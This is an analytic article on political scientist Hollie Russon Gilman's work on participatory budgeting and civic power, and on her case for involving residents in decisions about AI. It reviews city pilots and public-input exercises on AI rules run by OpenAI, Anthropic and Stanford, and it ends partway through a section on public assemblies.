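# Hollie Russon Gilman on Public Participation in AI Governance

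## Gilman's work on public participation before AI

Hollie Russon Gilman is a political scientist at New America, a US think tank, who studies how residents can take part in government decisions between elections. She is best known for her work on participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a public budget. More recently, she has argued that residents should help decide what role artificial intelligence plays in public life. She bases much of that argument on her earlier work on city budgets, community organising and public agencies.

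Gilman wrote her Harvard doctoral dissertation, *The Participatory Turn* (2012), on the arrival of participatory budgeting in the United States. She was Open Government and Innovation Advisor in the Obama White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to her New America biography, which lists her as a senior fellow in its Political Reform programme. Sunnylands' biography still placed her at New America in March 2026. Both biographies list her as an affiliate fellow at Harvard's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, but Harvard Kennedy School's page on her, probably the most reliable of the three sources on this point, dates the affiliation from 2016 to 2023.

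She has published two books. *Democracy Reinvented* (2016) grew out of the dissertation. *Civic Power* (2019), written with the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, is about why reforms that let the public participate so often leave the same people in charge.

### Four ways of involving the public

Public participation programs vary widely in how much say they give residents. Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, sorts them by who takes part, how participants communicate, and how closely their discussion connects to a public decision. In *The Difference in Design*, Gilman and Wampler (2019) use Fung's scheme to classify participatory budgeting as a process in which ordinary residents with a stake in the outcome deliberate and cast a vote that commits officials to act.

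A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery to be representative, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A deliberative poll uses surveys to measure the opinions of a representative sample before and after its members receive briefings and discuss the issue. Co-governance is a looser term for any arrangement in which government and residents or community groups share in making or carrying out decisions, so it overlaps with the others. Gilman and Mark Schmitt count both New York's participatory budgeting and Paris's permanent citizens' assembly as co-governance in their introduction to *Revitalizing Civic Engagement through Collaborative Governance* (2022), by Braxton, Ahmad and colleagues.

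| Method | Who takes part | How they come to be there | Does the result bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participatory budgeting | Residents, sometimes also people who work or study in the area | They volunteer | Yes, for a fixed sum of money |
| Citizens' assembly | A small group meant to mirror the population | Lottery | Not by itself; it recommends |
| Deliberative poll | A representative sample | Sampling | No |
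| Co-governance | Officials together with residents or community groups | Varies | Varies, but residents share in the decision |

Gilman has long cared most about whether public participation is binding. In *Engaging Citizens* (2016), she classed deliberative polls and structured town halls as "less empowered" forms of deliberation because their results are not binding. She had made the point more bluntly in *Transformative Deliberations* (2012), writing, "Participation must be more than consultative or performative – it must be binding." By that standard, a citizens' assembly would fall short if the government were free to ignore its recommendations.

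Participatory budgeting passes this test only with a qualification. The vote decides how to spend one year's money, but in Chicago and New York that money came from individual council members who had volunteered it and could stop doing so. Gilman and Wampler report that one Chicago ward stopped after a single year in which the process took too much time and drew too few voters.

### The New York pilot

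The largest early American trial ran in New York City from 2011 to 2012. The City Council had a poor reputation at the time. According to Participedia, an online archive of participation cases, its Speaker could set a member's discretionary budget anywhere between $3 million and $11 million, and several members had been linked to patronage scandals. Four members, drawn from both parties and from districts in Manhattan, the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, each agreed to let residents allocate at least $1 million. Residents could spend the money only on capital projects, meaning physical improvements such as park repairs and school equipment, and not on staff or running costs.

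A steering committee of community groups, council staff and researchers wrote the rules. Su (2012), a member of the committee, describes the bargaining in *Whose Budget?*. The committee opened the assemblies and the drafting work to anyone aged 16 or over who lived, worked, studied or owned a business in a district, or had a child at school there. It limited voting to residents aged 18 or over, including non-citizens. Most members present wanted younger people to vote too, but a few would not take part unless under-18s were excluded in the first year. The voting age later fell to 16 and then to 14.

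The process had four steps:

1. In October 2011 residents met in neighbourhood assemblies, learned how the budget worked and suggested projects.
2. From November to February, volunteers called budget delegates met in committees on themes such as parks or transport. They worked with city agencies to turn suggestions into costed proposals.
3. In February the delegates took their drafts back to a second round of assemblies for comment.
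4. In March 2012 residents voted.

The winning projects across the four districts totaled about $5.3 million. Voters in one Brooklyn district ranked a $150,000 repair of two broken school bathrooms first, just ahead of a composting site near the Gowanus Canal that would turn a ton of food waste a day into soil. Voters in the Manhattan and Bronx district chose as their top project a van for elderly residents and meal deliveries, and also spent $525,000 on security cameras in public housing.

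The evaluators' summary, the Urban Justice Center's *Participatory Budgeting in NYC* (2012), reports that 8,850 people took part, including 2,138 at assemblies, 251 budget delegates and almost 6,000 voters. A New York council district holds roughly 165,000 people, so the voters were a little under one percent of residents of the four districts. They were more varied than the usual electorate. In the Manhattan and Bronx district, 22% of them had household incomes below $10,000, against 4% of those who voted in the 2009 council election. Women made up 62% of voters and 65% of delegates, and 44% of voters had never before worked with neighbours to solve a local problem. But only 37% of voters had household incomes under $50,000, close to the median for the four districts, so the poorer half of the population was still under-represented.

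In *Democracy Reinvented*, Gilman argues that people who took part in participatory budgeting mostly gained "civic rewards": knowledge of how local government works, direct contact with officials, a sense of community and practice at leading. These mattered more to participants than projects such as bathrooms and cameras. The surveys offer modest support. The share of delegates who felt "very comfortable" contacting government agencies and officials rose from 34% to 44%, but the delegates were volunteers and the summary includes no comparison group.

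The spending changed less. By Gilman's count, 62% of the pilot's projects were conventional and 38% innovative, while in comparable districts without participatory budgeting 15% were innovative. "Practicality triumphed," she wrote in the book (p. 64). That gap is large, but it rests on four districts and on Gilman's own criteria for what counts as innovative. Two otherwise friendly reviewers wanted to see more of the data: the political scientist Celina Su, in *Re-Engaging the Disenfranchised* (2016), and Josh Lerner of the nonprofit Participatory Budgeting Project, who reviewed *Democracy Reinvented* for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Both were involved in the pilot, Su as a member of the steering committee and Lerner through his organisation, which helped run it.

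Gilman observed the delegates' committees most closely. The pilot was supposed to include everyone in an open discussion and also produce projects the city could build, and in the committees these two aims conflicted. *Transformative Deliberations* follows several committees to show how each one settled the conflict.

In "District A" (Gilman disguised the names), a brisk facilitator ran a committee of mostly white, well-educated professionals. He allowed no discussion of the proposals at the last meeting before the vote. Most delegates were grateful for the efficiency, but one whose arts project had failed to get the approval it needed from several agencies was not. She felt nobody had given it a chance because it was unusual.

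The committee in "District C" included a high-school student, two activists and a man living in a homeless shelter. Its facilitator had no training and missed about half the meetings. One session began 45 minutes late and ended with no agreed next steps, though everyone had spoken. Council members and organisers later warned the group that its creative project was neither feasible nor likely to win, but the four delegates present kept it on the ballot. The project lost badly, and the delegates told Gilman they had no regrets.

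Gilman argues that firm facilitation could help when delegates came from very different backgrounds. In "District B", after tempers had run so high that one delegate left a meeting in tears, it kept the committee focused on its projects and gave people time to get to know one another. But among like-minded, affluent delegates, it tended to exclude unusual ideas. She advises structuring the work around results while leaving room for a few ideas with little chance of success. That seems sensible, although facilitators, wealth and diversity all varied at once across the four districts, and Gilman concedes that another model might or might not have done better.

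The process also took a lot of effort. The pilot raised about $200,000 less than its organisers had expected, and most of the people running it donated their time. It still grew, and by 2014–15 some 51,000 New Yorkers were voting on about $32 million. Because each council member had to opt in, the scheme never covered more than 33 of the 51 districts, and advocates won a citywide version through a change to the city charter. Its organisers describe in the National Civic League's *Does Mixing Civic Assemblies and Participatory Budgeting Make Either Process Better?* how they added selection by lottery to the older open-door model. The current programme, The People's Money, has borough assemblies that shape the ballot before the public votes.

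### From good governance to power

*Democracy Reinvented* presented participatory budgeting as part of a "good governance agenda" (p. 55) of transparency, participation and accountability. Su objected in a review that the book gave little attention to power and equity, even though equity was one of the main goals in the pilot's rulebook. City agencies decided which proposals counted as feasible. One participant told researchers that he had learned from the rules to "think small", so he gave up on affordable housing and backed projects he knew would get through.

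Gilman came to a similar view of the American programmes. Participatory budgeting began in 1989 in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where at its height it controlled 15% or more of the municipal budget. Many Brazilian programmes use an index that gives more money per head to poorer neighbourhoods. Chicago and New York had about $1 million per district and no such rule. Gilman and Wampler wrote of the two cities' programmes, "It is not about building broad-based power," and found it unclear whether the American money was reaching the places that needed it most.

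*Civic Power*, which came out the same year, is about power. Rahman and Gilman use "civic power" to mean residents' lasting, organised ability to influence government decisions. They argue that American democracy was in chronic trouble well before the 2016 election (pp. 2–5). In their account, policy responds more to organised interests than to the general public. Business groups have organised very effectively since the 1970s, while unions and other mass-membership bodies have shrunk or given way to professional advocates (pp. 5–7). Long-standing exclusion by race and gender makes the imbalance worse (pp. 9–10).

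If that is right, most reforms aim at the wrong target. In an excerpt in *The Forge*, a magazine for organisers, Rahman and Gilman sort conventional reform into four hypotheses about what has gone wrong:

- People have become uncivil, and need better dialogue.
- Government is opaque, and needs to publish more.
- Government lacks expertise, and needs more data and more distance from politics.
- Special interests have hijacked an otherwise sound system, and someone needs to tame them.

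The authors grant that each of the four has some truth in it, but object that all of them assume the public would agree on sensible policy if the information were better and politics were less heated. Some people benefit from the present arrangement and will defend it. Asking the public for its views does nothing to stop them, because the participants go home after the consultation, while the organised groups are still there when officials make the decision.

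This is also the core of the book's criticism of technocratic governance, in which mainly experts and officials make the rules and the public has little part in setting aims. Rahman and Gilman say that "technocratic reforms" may make government more efficient but do little to shift the balance of power. They fault liberals for insulating agencies from democracy out of an "apolitical, technocratic commitment" to good governance, and they want public bodies to give up "an obsession with efficiency, privatization, and technocratic decision-making". The first chapter makes the same criticism of "civic technology", the digital platforms that promise to connect citizens with government (p. 3), and chapter 5, *Bureaucratizing Participation* (2019), starts from the same failing in legalistic reforms of administrative procedure. Gilman had worked on open government herself, so she is partly criticising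 her own former field. Rahman and Gilman do not reject expertise itself, since they want strong agencies and want government to treat experienced community organisers as experts too.

Organising is the first half of their remedy, and they distinguish it sharply from mobilising. Mobilising gets people to vote or sign something once, while organising builds groups that last from one campaign to the next, train leaders from the communities concerned, and can put pressure on officials all year. As a warning, they cite the 2008 Obama campaign, whose volunteer energy they say ended up in "email fundraising machines". Organising also lets people work out the causes of their problems together. Workers who begin with a grievance about wages, for example, may go on to ask what their employer's investors are demanding.

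The second half concerns institutions, because even a well-organised group needs a way to influence decisions. Rahman and Gilman focus mainly on administrative agencies, where officials settle much of what a law means in practice. They call for "hooks and levers", formal points at which community groups can affect a decision. Examples include guaranteed seats for the people concerned, participatory budgeting (pp. 172–82), and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's early efforts to involve affected communities in setting its agenda (pp. 143–50). Agencies would also have to hire and train people who can run such processes, brief participants properly and turn a discussion into usable recommendations. Rahman and Gilman note that officials seldom invest in those skills.

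Their examples show how fragile the levers are. The 1960s War on Poverty required "maximum feasible participation" by poor communities, and a backlash followed. By 2019 the authors were calling the consumer bureau "now-neutered". They would reply that this is why organising has to accompany institutional change, which is reasonable but makes the remedy slow. The book is also less enthusiastic about deliberation than Gilman's later articles on citizens' assemblies might suggest. An assembly picked by lottery has no members to mobilise once it disbands, and the book's index lists deliberative democracy under "conventional reform" (pp. 15–17).

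### Co-governance in Lexington

New America's 2022 report gives an example of shared decision-making in an ordinary city. Gilman and her colleague Lizbeth Lucero interviewed Richard Young, who runs CivicLex, a nonprofit in Lexington, Kentucky. Residents there could comment on a measure at the final council meeting, when members were about to approve it and little could change. CivicLex interviewed a thousand people about how they dealt with city government and asked what it would take for the public to be heard earlier. It then worked with residents and city officials on recommendations for changing the council's procedure. The boards that oversee CivicLex projects like this are about half residents and half city staff.

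When the report appeared, the council was still considering the recommendations, so residents had helped design the change but elected members kept the final say. This falls short of Gilman's 2012 standard of binding participation. The account also comes from Young, who heads the organisation that did the work, and it does not show that policy changed as a result. He acknowledges that Lexington's single city-county government and non-partisan elections help, and that CivicLex takes no position on the issues it explains. He doubts that the work could be done at the same scale in a larger city, because it depends on residents and officials getting to know one another.

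## Gilman's case for involving the public in decisions about AI

Gilman argues that AI can help residents take part in local government, for example by sorting thousands of survey answers that officials would never have time to read. Gilman also argues that residents should help decide how governments use AI and what standards it has to meet. The first doesn't guarantee the second, since a city could easily buy software to read public comments without consulting residents about the decision.

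She has written little on either claim. The main texts are three co-written opinion articles in *Next City*, a magazine about urban policy, and two interviews with a Harvard programme on technology in city government. The 2023 article, with Grace Levin, is mostly about AI as an aid to participation. Gilman and Sarah Jacob of New America make both claims in the 2024 article, and in the 2025 article they ask what can go wrong when cities collect opinions through digital tools. Gilman made her fullest argument for giving residents a say over AI before any of these articles, in an interview she gave when *Civic Power* was new.

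### AI as an aid to participation

In *The Digital Tools Unlocking Democracy In Our Cities*, Gilman and Levin (2023) describe a youth budget in Helsinki that lets anyone aged 12 to 17 propose and vote on projects such as a Halloween walk or an after-school club. Helsinki has experimented with using AI on its online platform to find common themes in the surveys and votes. Gilman and Levin also describe Pol.is, an online tool in which participants vote on one another's short statements and software groups the people who vote alike. Taiwan used it to look for agreement on regulating Uber, and Louisville, Kentucky, used it for discussions of public safety and the environment. Gilman and Levin acknowledge worries about surveillance and bias, but present these cities as evidence that the same technology can strengthen democratic institutions.

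The examples in *Cities Are at the Forefront of AI and Civic Engagement* (Gilman and Jacob, 2024) are further from decision-making. Gilman and Jacob report that Boston uses AI to analyse calls to 311, the number residents ring about non-emergency problems. The analysis can quickly show which neighbourhoods get better service, so officials can spend their time closing the gaps.

Call records cover only the people who call, so a neighbourhood with broken streetlights and few callers could look well served. Gilman touched on this problem in *The Future of Civic Engagement*, when she told Katherine Hillenbrand that cities could not wait passively for people to come to city hall or "use the 311 app". In *People Powered Gen AI*, a paper on Boston's city website, Williams, Beery and Conley (2024) argue that people must check what generative AI produces for civic engagement and put it in context.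 That would help here only if the people checking knew who was missing from the data.

Gilman and Jacob's other main example is Boti, a chatbot that the city of Buenos Aires runs on WhatsApp. It directs people to services such as bike sharing and social care, and can pass sensitive matters such as domestic abuse to a human operator. Gilman and Jacob say more than 5 million residents use it each month, with more than 11 million users in some months. The city proper has about 3 million inhabitants, so those figures must include people from elsewhere or count some people more than once. Boti is clearly popular, but it helps people use existing city services and gives them no part in designing them.

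### Pre-engagement

Gilman's most direct published statement on public involvement in AI policy is also in the 2024 article, where she and Jacob write that local officials recognise they "must pre-engage the public" to work out what role AI should play in civic life. Pre-engagement means consulting and educating residents about that role before a city adopts AI. What cities learn would inform the ethical standards they use to assess AI systems.

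The wording is cautious. Gilman and Jacob attribute the "must" to officials, though they evidently agree with it. Residents would inform the standards, but officials would be free to write them. This would fail Gilman's 2012 test that participation must be binding, because the residents' role is only consultative. She and Jacob do want the conversation to continue after adoption, since they compare democracy to an algorithm that needs continuous feedback. New America's *2024 Year in Review* (2024) reprints that passage.

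Their example of cities organising around AI shows how far practice was from involving the public. San José set up the GovAI Coalition in November 2023 to help agencies set up their own AI governance programmes, and by the time of the article it had more than 400 public servants from 150 local governments. This help is useful, especially for small towns where nobody on staff knows the subject, but a network of officials is not public participation. On its own, the coalition would be a fairly good example of the technocratic governance that *Civic Power* criticises.

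In her interview with Hillenbrand, Gilman also argues that communities need a say in algorithmic decision-making because new technologies may do disproportionate harm to places that are already short of resources. She rejects the idea that the subject is too hard for the public. She says officials should narrow down a complex issue, build a structured process around it, and "give up a little bit of their power" to the people most affected. She hoped that within five years cities would be holding much more deliberate conversations with residents about data governance and the use of algorithms in policy.

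Gilman is more flexible than she was in 2012 about how much power residents should have. She tells Hillenbrand that officials need not do everything a community asks, as long as real decisions are still open and officials explain any refusal. This is easier for a city to accept than a binding vote. It also relies heavily on the explanation, even though officials can usually find reasons for refusing.

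In a later podcast, *The Pre-Decisional Opportunity in Community Engagement*, Gilman told Stephen Goldsmith that residents should help set the agenda before everything is "baked". Her example is New Rochelle, New York, which used virtual reality to involve residents in the early planning of its downtown. She adds that sensors and similar technologies are often invisible to the people they affect, so residents may not know there is anything to discuss. That seems to be the best reason for including education in pre-engagement.

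### The argument step by step

Gilman has never set the case out formally. Put together from these texts, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Cities already use AI in everyday services. Gilman and Jacob state this in 2024.
2. New technologies, algorithms included, may do the most harm to communities with the fewest resources. Gilman states this in the Hillenbrand interview.
3. Residents know things about their neighbourhoods that officials do not. Gilman states this about parks and libraries, and its extension to AI is an inference.
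4. Where to use AI, and what counts as acceptable use, are partly questions of values that technical experts cannot settle. This is an inference, though the criticism of technocratic governance in *Civic Power* points the same way.
5. Residents can deal with complex issues if officials narrow the question and structure the discussion. Gilman states this in the Hillenbrand interview.
6. Participation should begin before officials have made the main choices. Gilman states this in the Goldsmith podcast about civic engagement in general.
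7. So cities should consult and educate residents about AI before adopting it, and should use what they learn in setting ethical standards. Gilman and Jacob state this conclusion in 2024, as something officials recognise.

The stronger conclusion that residents' decisions about AI should bind the city would also require accepting Gilman's 2012 standard, which she has not applied to AI.

The inference about local knowledge is the weakest. People who use a park every day know what is wrong with it, but they may not know that an algorithm ranks their benefits claims, or how often it makes mistakes. Residents can still say what they would find intrusive or unfair, so the argument probably works better for setting limits and priorities than for judging a system's accuracy.

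Narrowing the question is also in tension with involving people early, because whoever narrows it decides much of the answer. If staff ask residents which streets a camera should cover, they have already decided that there will be a camera. New York's agencies had similar power in participatory budgeting because they judged which proposals were feasible. Gilman partly addresses this by asking for agenda-setting as well as structured discussion, but she does not explain how a city should combine the two on technical subjects.

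### The 2025 questions and a test in San José

In *Tech Can Help Cities Rebuild Civic Life, If We Let People In*, Gilman and Jacob (2025) argue that digital tools can make it easier for people to be heard and help rebuild trust. They suggest that organisers use moderated channels on Discord, a chat platform, to discuss housing or young people's mental health. But they also ask who controls the platforms and the data, how public input becomes policy, whether participants hear what became of it, and where "sentiment mining" ends and genuine deliberation begins.

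A case from Texas shows why the last question matters. Data-Smart City Solutions, the Harvard programme that interviewed Gilman, reports that officials in Sugar Land used AI to mine anonymised social-media posts, then used the results to show a sceptical city council that a new transit service was popular. The council may well have learned something true. But the city had not asked the people posting a question, and they had not deliberated about the service or heard the case against it. Most of them probably did not know that the council would see their views.

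Gilman and Jacob ask these questions about civic technology generally, but they also apply to a city's own AI systems. A good test is San José, which planned to use AI to detect objects and hazards on its streets and consulted residents during the first phase of the pilot. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026, describes what happened.

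San José does well at turning public input into policy. It gathered views through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and discussions with bike advocates and the Lived Experience Advisory Board of Silicon Valley. Residents objected on privacy grounds to detecting homeless encampments and graffiti, so the city dropped both from testing and started with potholes and rubbish. It plans to add hazards such as blocked bike lanes in the next phase, also in response to comments. Dropping encampments was a real concession, because a system that detects tents could easily become a tool for clearing them.

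The other answers are less clear. The GovAI Coalition does not report who holds the images or for how long, although its sample agenda for a session on an object-detection pilot has residents discuss both questions. San José has promised continuing dialogue, but the coalition does not mention whether the people consulted received a report on the result. The facilitated discussions allowed more deliberation than a survey, but the city was mainly collecting concerns. It had already decided to explore the technology, and residents influenced how it would be used. San José founded the coalition, so a critic of the pilot might describe it differently.

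### What cities made of pre-engagement

The rest of the handbook shows how officials turned pre-engagement into a procedure. The GovAI Coalition wants cities to seek residents' views on which uses of AI to pursue as well as how to carry them out, which is close to what Gilman and Jacob called for. The handbook does not credit them. Its introduction links to a Data & Society brief on public participation in AI, but that brief is by a different Gilman, the law professor Michele Gilman. The cities may have come to the idea another way.

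Under the handbook, officials choose a level of participation from a scale drawn up by the International Association for Public Participation. From lowest to highest, the levels are informing residents, consulting them, involving them throughout, collaborating with them on the decision, and empowering them to make the final decision. Because informing is one of the levels, a city that does only that can still say it has followed the handbook. Even at the highest level, senior leaders or the city council approve the transfer of authority in the handbook's worked example.

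A typical exercise takes two to six months. Staff first decide which decisions the public can influence and identify the people the system will affect. They then advertise, hold the meetings or surveys, report back within about a month and spend another month or two working the results into the project. The sample session lasts 90 minutes, with up to about ten community members and staff. Residents spend 15 minutes on their hopes, 15 on their concerns and 15 on their expectations about matters such as who can see the data. The template invitation offers each participant a $100 gift card and the partner organisation $300.

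Officials are to start this outreach when someone proposes a specific technology, such as a licence-plate reader or a 311 chatbot, and to ask both whether and how to use it. Gilman and Jacob had in mind an earlier, more general conversation, before a city has settled what role, if any, AI should play. Waiting for a specific proposal does have an advantage, because people can say much more about a camera on their own street than about "AI in civic life", and Gilman herself recommends narrowing complex issues.

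The GovAI Coalition calls public participation a "democratic imperative" when AI supports decisions such as who qualifies for a public programme. It also gives officials talking points for persuading reluctant bosses, including that early engagement can "reduce public resistance to change" and lets the agency "shape the narrative". These arguments probably do persuade department heads. But if the aim is to reduce resistance, a resident who thinks the city should not buy the system at all becomes an obstacle. Gilman warned Hillenbrand against engagement that amounts to a "PR campaign", and some of these talking points come close to recommending that.

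The handbook's best argument for consulting the public early concerns a health-insurance algorithm that used past spending to measure medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who were sicker than white patients at the same level of spending. Checks that rely on data from a running system come too late for the people it has already harmed. The coalition thinks patients' groups would probably have raised the right questions if the insurer had explained the algorithm to them first. That is plausible but untested, and it depends on the insurer disclosing the spending measure.

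Portland, Oregon, came closest to pre-engagement in Gilman and Jacob's sense. In May 2024, weeks after their article appeared, the city held a public conversation on the ethical use of AI in local government. It first ran two introductory sessions on AI, one in English and one in Spanish. The GovAI Coalition reports that residents' recommendations directly informed internal policies such as algorithmic impact assessments and AI audits, but it does not identify a rule that Portland would have written differently without them.

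Long Beach, California, focused on education. It used 280 survey responses to plan five workshops where residents tried chatbots with a facilitator. Participants reported understanding AI better and trusting the city's use of it more. More trust is a good result only if the city deserves it, and the workshops gave residents no decision to make. The handbook suggests measuring success with a short before-and-after survey of trust and concerns, which has the same problem. The survey would show whether participants felt better afterward, but a city would also need to record what it changed.

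### Assemblies on other subjects

Gilman has written often about citizens' assemblies, but not about assemblies on AI. With Jacob and Amy Eisenstein, she argued in 2024 that assemblies help elected officials deal with polarising issues and stay closer to their community's priorities. For the same year, New America also lists an article on a child care assembly and an event on a youth homelessness assembly in Deschutes, Oregon. New America's *Political Reform Year in Review* (2025) lists a guide for funders of assemblies and a proposal, with Jacob and Logan Hage, to involve community colleges. In January 2026 Gilman moderated a panel that Ehsassi and Speidel (2026) describe in *Wisdom of the Crowds*. Boulder's assembly had spent seven Saturdays on plans for neighbourhoods where people can reach essential services within 15 minutes, and Dayton had not yet chosen a topic.

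In 2025 Gilman and Jacob also published *Listening at Scale in California*, an account of the Possibility Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, which helps public agencies design consultations with residents. The Lab's director, Lerman, describes its method in *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance* (2026). An agency and its community partners first agree on a purpose, assemble a team and choose a format. They then hold the discussions, turn the results into recommendations and test what results from them. One project is meant to inform state policy on climate, land use and energy, according to *Policymaking for Impact* (2025), a sponsored CalMatters article.

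The Lab's method is not specific to AI, but it addresses two of Gilman and Jacob's questions. Lerman says agencies must at least report back on which suggestions they adopted and why they rejected others. She also distinguishes digital tools that add up opinions on a large scale from assemblies, where people weigh trade-offs slowly. By that distinction, the AI analysis of survey answers in Helsinki could support a deliberation but not replace one.

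The April 2025 article appears to be Gilman's latest on technology and participation, and its questions are about civic tools in general. In her published work, she does not appear to have endorsed citizens' assemblies on AI, AI laboratories' own public-input projects, or alignment assemblies, the Collective Intelligence Project's name for processes that gather public views to guide how AI is built or governed. Her case is about city governments, and applying it to AI companies would take a further argument, because residents can vote out a mayor who ignores them but not a company's executives.

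## What happened when the public was asked about AI rules

AI companies began asking the public about rules for their systems in 2023, and several groups have since asked residents of American states and counties similar questions. Gilman did not run these exercises and does not appear to have endorsed them. They are useful evidence for judging her case for public participation because they gave ordinary people time and information to think about AI before saying what they wanted. Participants generally handled the subject well. The companies and governments usually promised to listen but did not commit to acting on what they heard.

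### The first experiments with AI companies

The Collective Intelligence Project is a US nonprofit that tries to bring public views into decisions about technology. Its founding statement on AI, *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, argues that market incentives among a few firms cannot settle what people want from AI, and that policy moves too slowly to do so instead. The organisation's response was the alignment assembly. Despite the name, most participants in the best-known assemblies answered questions online and never met.

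The assembly with OpenAI ran for two weeks in June 2023. As the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes, 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, were shown two endings at a time to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for everyone, and picked the one they preferred. They could also add their own. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, including the five ranked highest. The top statement was about people relying too heavily on something they do not understand. The lowest-ranked was a call to drop regulation and let the technology "run wild".

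The organisers hoped to learn which risks AI developers should write tests for. Participants cared more about who would oversee the technology than about any single risk, and oversight is hard to turn into a test. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. Removing them was reasonable for a list of tests, but as a result the ranking does not show how many people would have preferred to stop developing AI.

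OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant joining a discussion with participants and responding to the findings. Six people, recruited from among the first to volunteer, took part. One of them, who used ChatGPT every day, feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". In its published reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it had already begun. It promised to support research in line with the recommendations but did not name any product or release it would change.

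The same reply mentions ten teams around the world that OpenAI was working with through a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI. OpenAI presented the programme as one of several ways for outsiders to contribute while it deployed its systems. The reply did not commit the company to adopting any of the teams' ideas.

Other partners made firmer promises. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists a 2023 process on generative AI with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The results were to shape a government ideas competition and enter policy over the following year. Another process, with the Creative Commons Foundation, was about how the foundation should respond when developers train AI on work under its open licences. Both partners consulted the public on a decision of their own, which makes it easier to check later whether the public's answer mattered.

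### A constitution written from public votes

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by training a model on rules that the public had helped write. It already used a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles in plain language and the model learns by judging its own answers against them. One advantage, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), is that the public can read and debate the principles. The older approach relied on the choices of paid raters, and outsiders had little hope of working out what values those choices reflected.

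In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, what principles an AI should follow. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing such constitutions, summarises the process, which went roughly like this:

1. Members of the public proposed guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them.
2. Researchers used the votes to select guidelines.
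3. They grouped the selected guidelines by hand and rewrote them as principles, which together made up the constitution.
4. They fine-tuned a language model on that constitution.
5. They evaluated the model, including against one that followed Anthropic's own constitution.

The third step gave the researchers a good deal of discretion. They had to turn voters' sentences into instructions a model could learn from, and small changes of wording can change what a rule allows. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) records that Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project did this work with Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic. Anthropic employees therefore helped translate the public's wishes into rules for their own company's model. The risk of distortion is smaller than it might be because Anthropic published the finished constitution,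 and anyone can compare it with the company's own.

The team tested the model's performance and its political leanings. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the public's model did as well as Anthropic's or better. This is evidence that rules chosen by amateurs don't make a worse product. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the rules the public chose, since a model can score well on general tests and still ignore a particular rule. When *C3AI* appeared, researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also notes that the process was a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose applied to everyone.

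It is less clear how much the experiment affected the Claude models that people use. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for them, which mostly explains why the model should behave in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles. It is an open question whether public input shaped that document. The 2023 method would probably need changes to suit it, because voting on short statements works better for a list of rules than for a long piece of reasoning.

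In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project announced a new round of its Global Dialogues, which ask people in many countries about AI. It also joined a larger exercise, run from Stanford, on AI agents.

### Deliberative polls at Stanford

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has worked with Meta on deliberative polls that the company calls Community Forums. Participants answer two surveys and can question experts in between. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024), Chang, Ciesla and colleagues analysed the forum on generative AI. It had 1,545 participants, according to the *Science and Technology* page of CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab.

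Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that people in the Meta forums were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. She gives a total of 1,500 participants for two forums in six countries, which conflicts with the figure of 1,545 for one forum alone. Siu helps run the polls, so she has an interest in making them look worthwhile, but she also argues that voluntary experiments like these "aren't enough".

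In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a joint forum for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In it, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Civil society groups and academics checked the briefing materials for balance. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before finalising anything.

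Participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). In both countries, they preferred agents that adapted to their culture, but they wanted the agent to ask about their preferences rather than guess them from their location or language. That finding is more valuable than a general wish for trustworthy AI because a product team could use it immediately.

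Neither page identifies a product that a company changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which were already the company's priorities. Meta called public consultation an important step. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, so the companies had largely decided to build agents before the participants deliberated. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

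Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, acknowledges in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that many of the early efforts were seen as "nice to have" and were easily cut off from the real decisions. He thinks public anger about AI has now made it risky for companies and governments to continue that way.

In October 2025 the lab also polled people on legislation, gathering 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 and 67. Control groups help separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news, which matters because opinion on AI moves quickly. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, which Rose cites as a sign that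 policymakers struggle to keep up with the technology.

### Public assemblies on AI

Assemblies usually involve fewer people than deliberative polls and require more from each participant. In October 2023 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and the Center for New Democratic Processes held the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which Brookings describes as the country's first national deliberative event on AI. Forty randomly selected people from 21 states met by video over eight days. They heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists and were paid by the organisers for their time, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Public Opinion on AI*.

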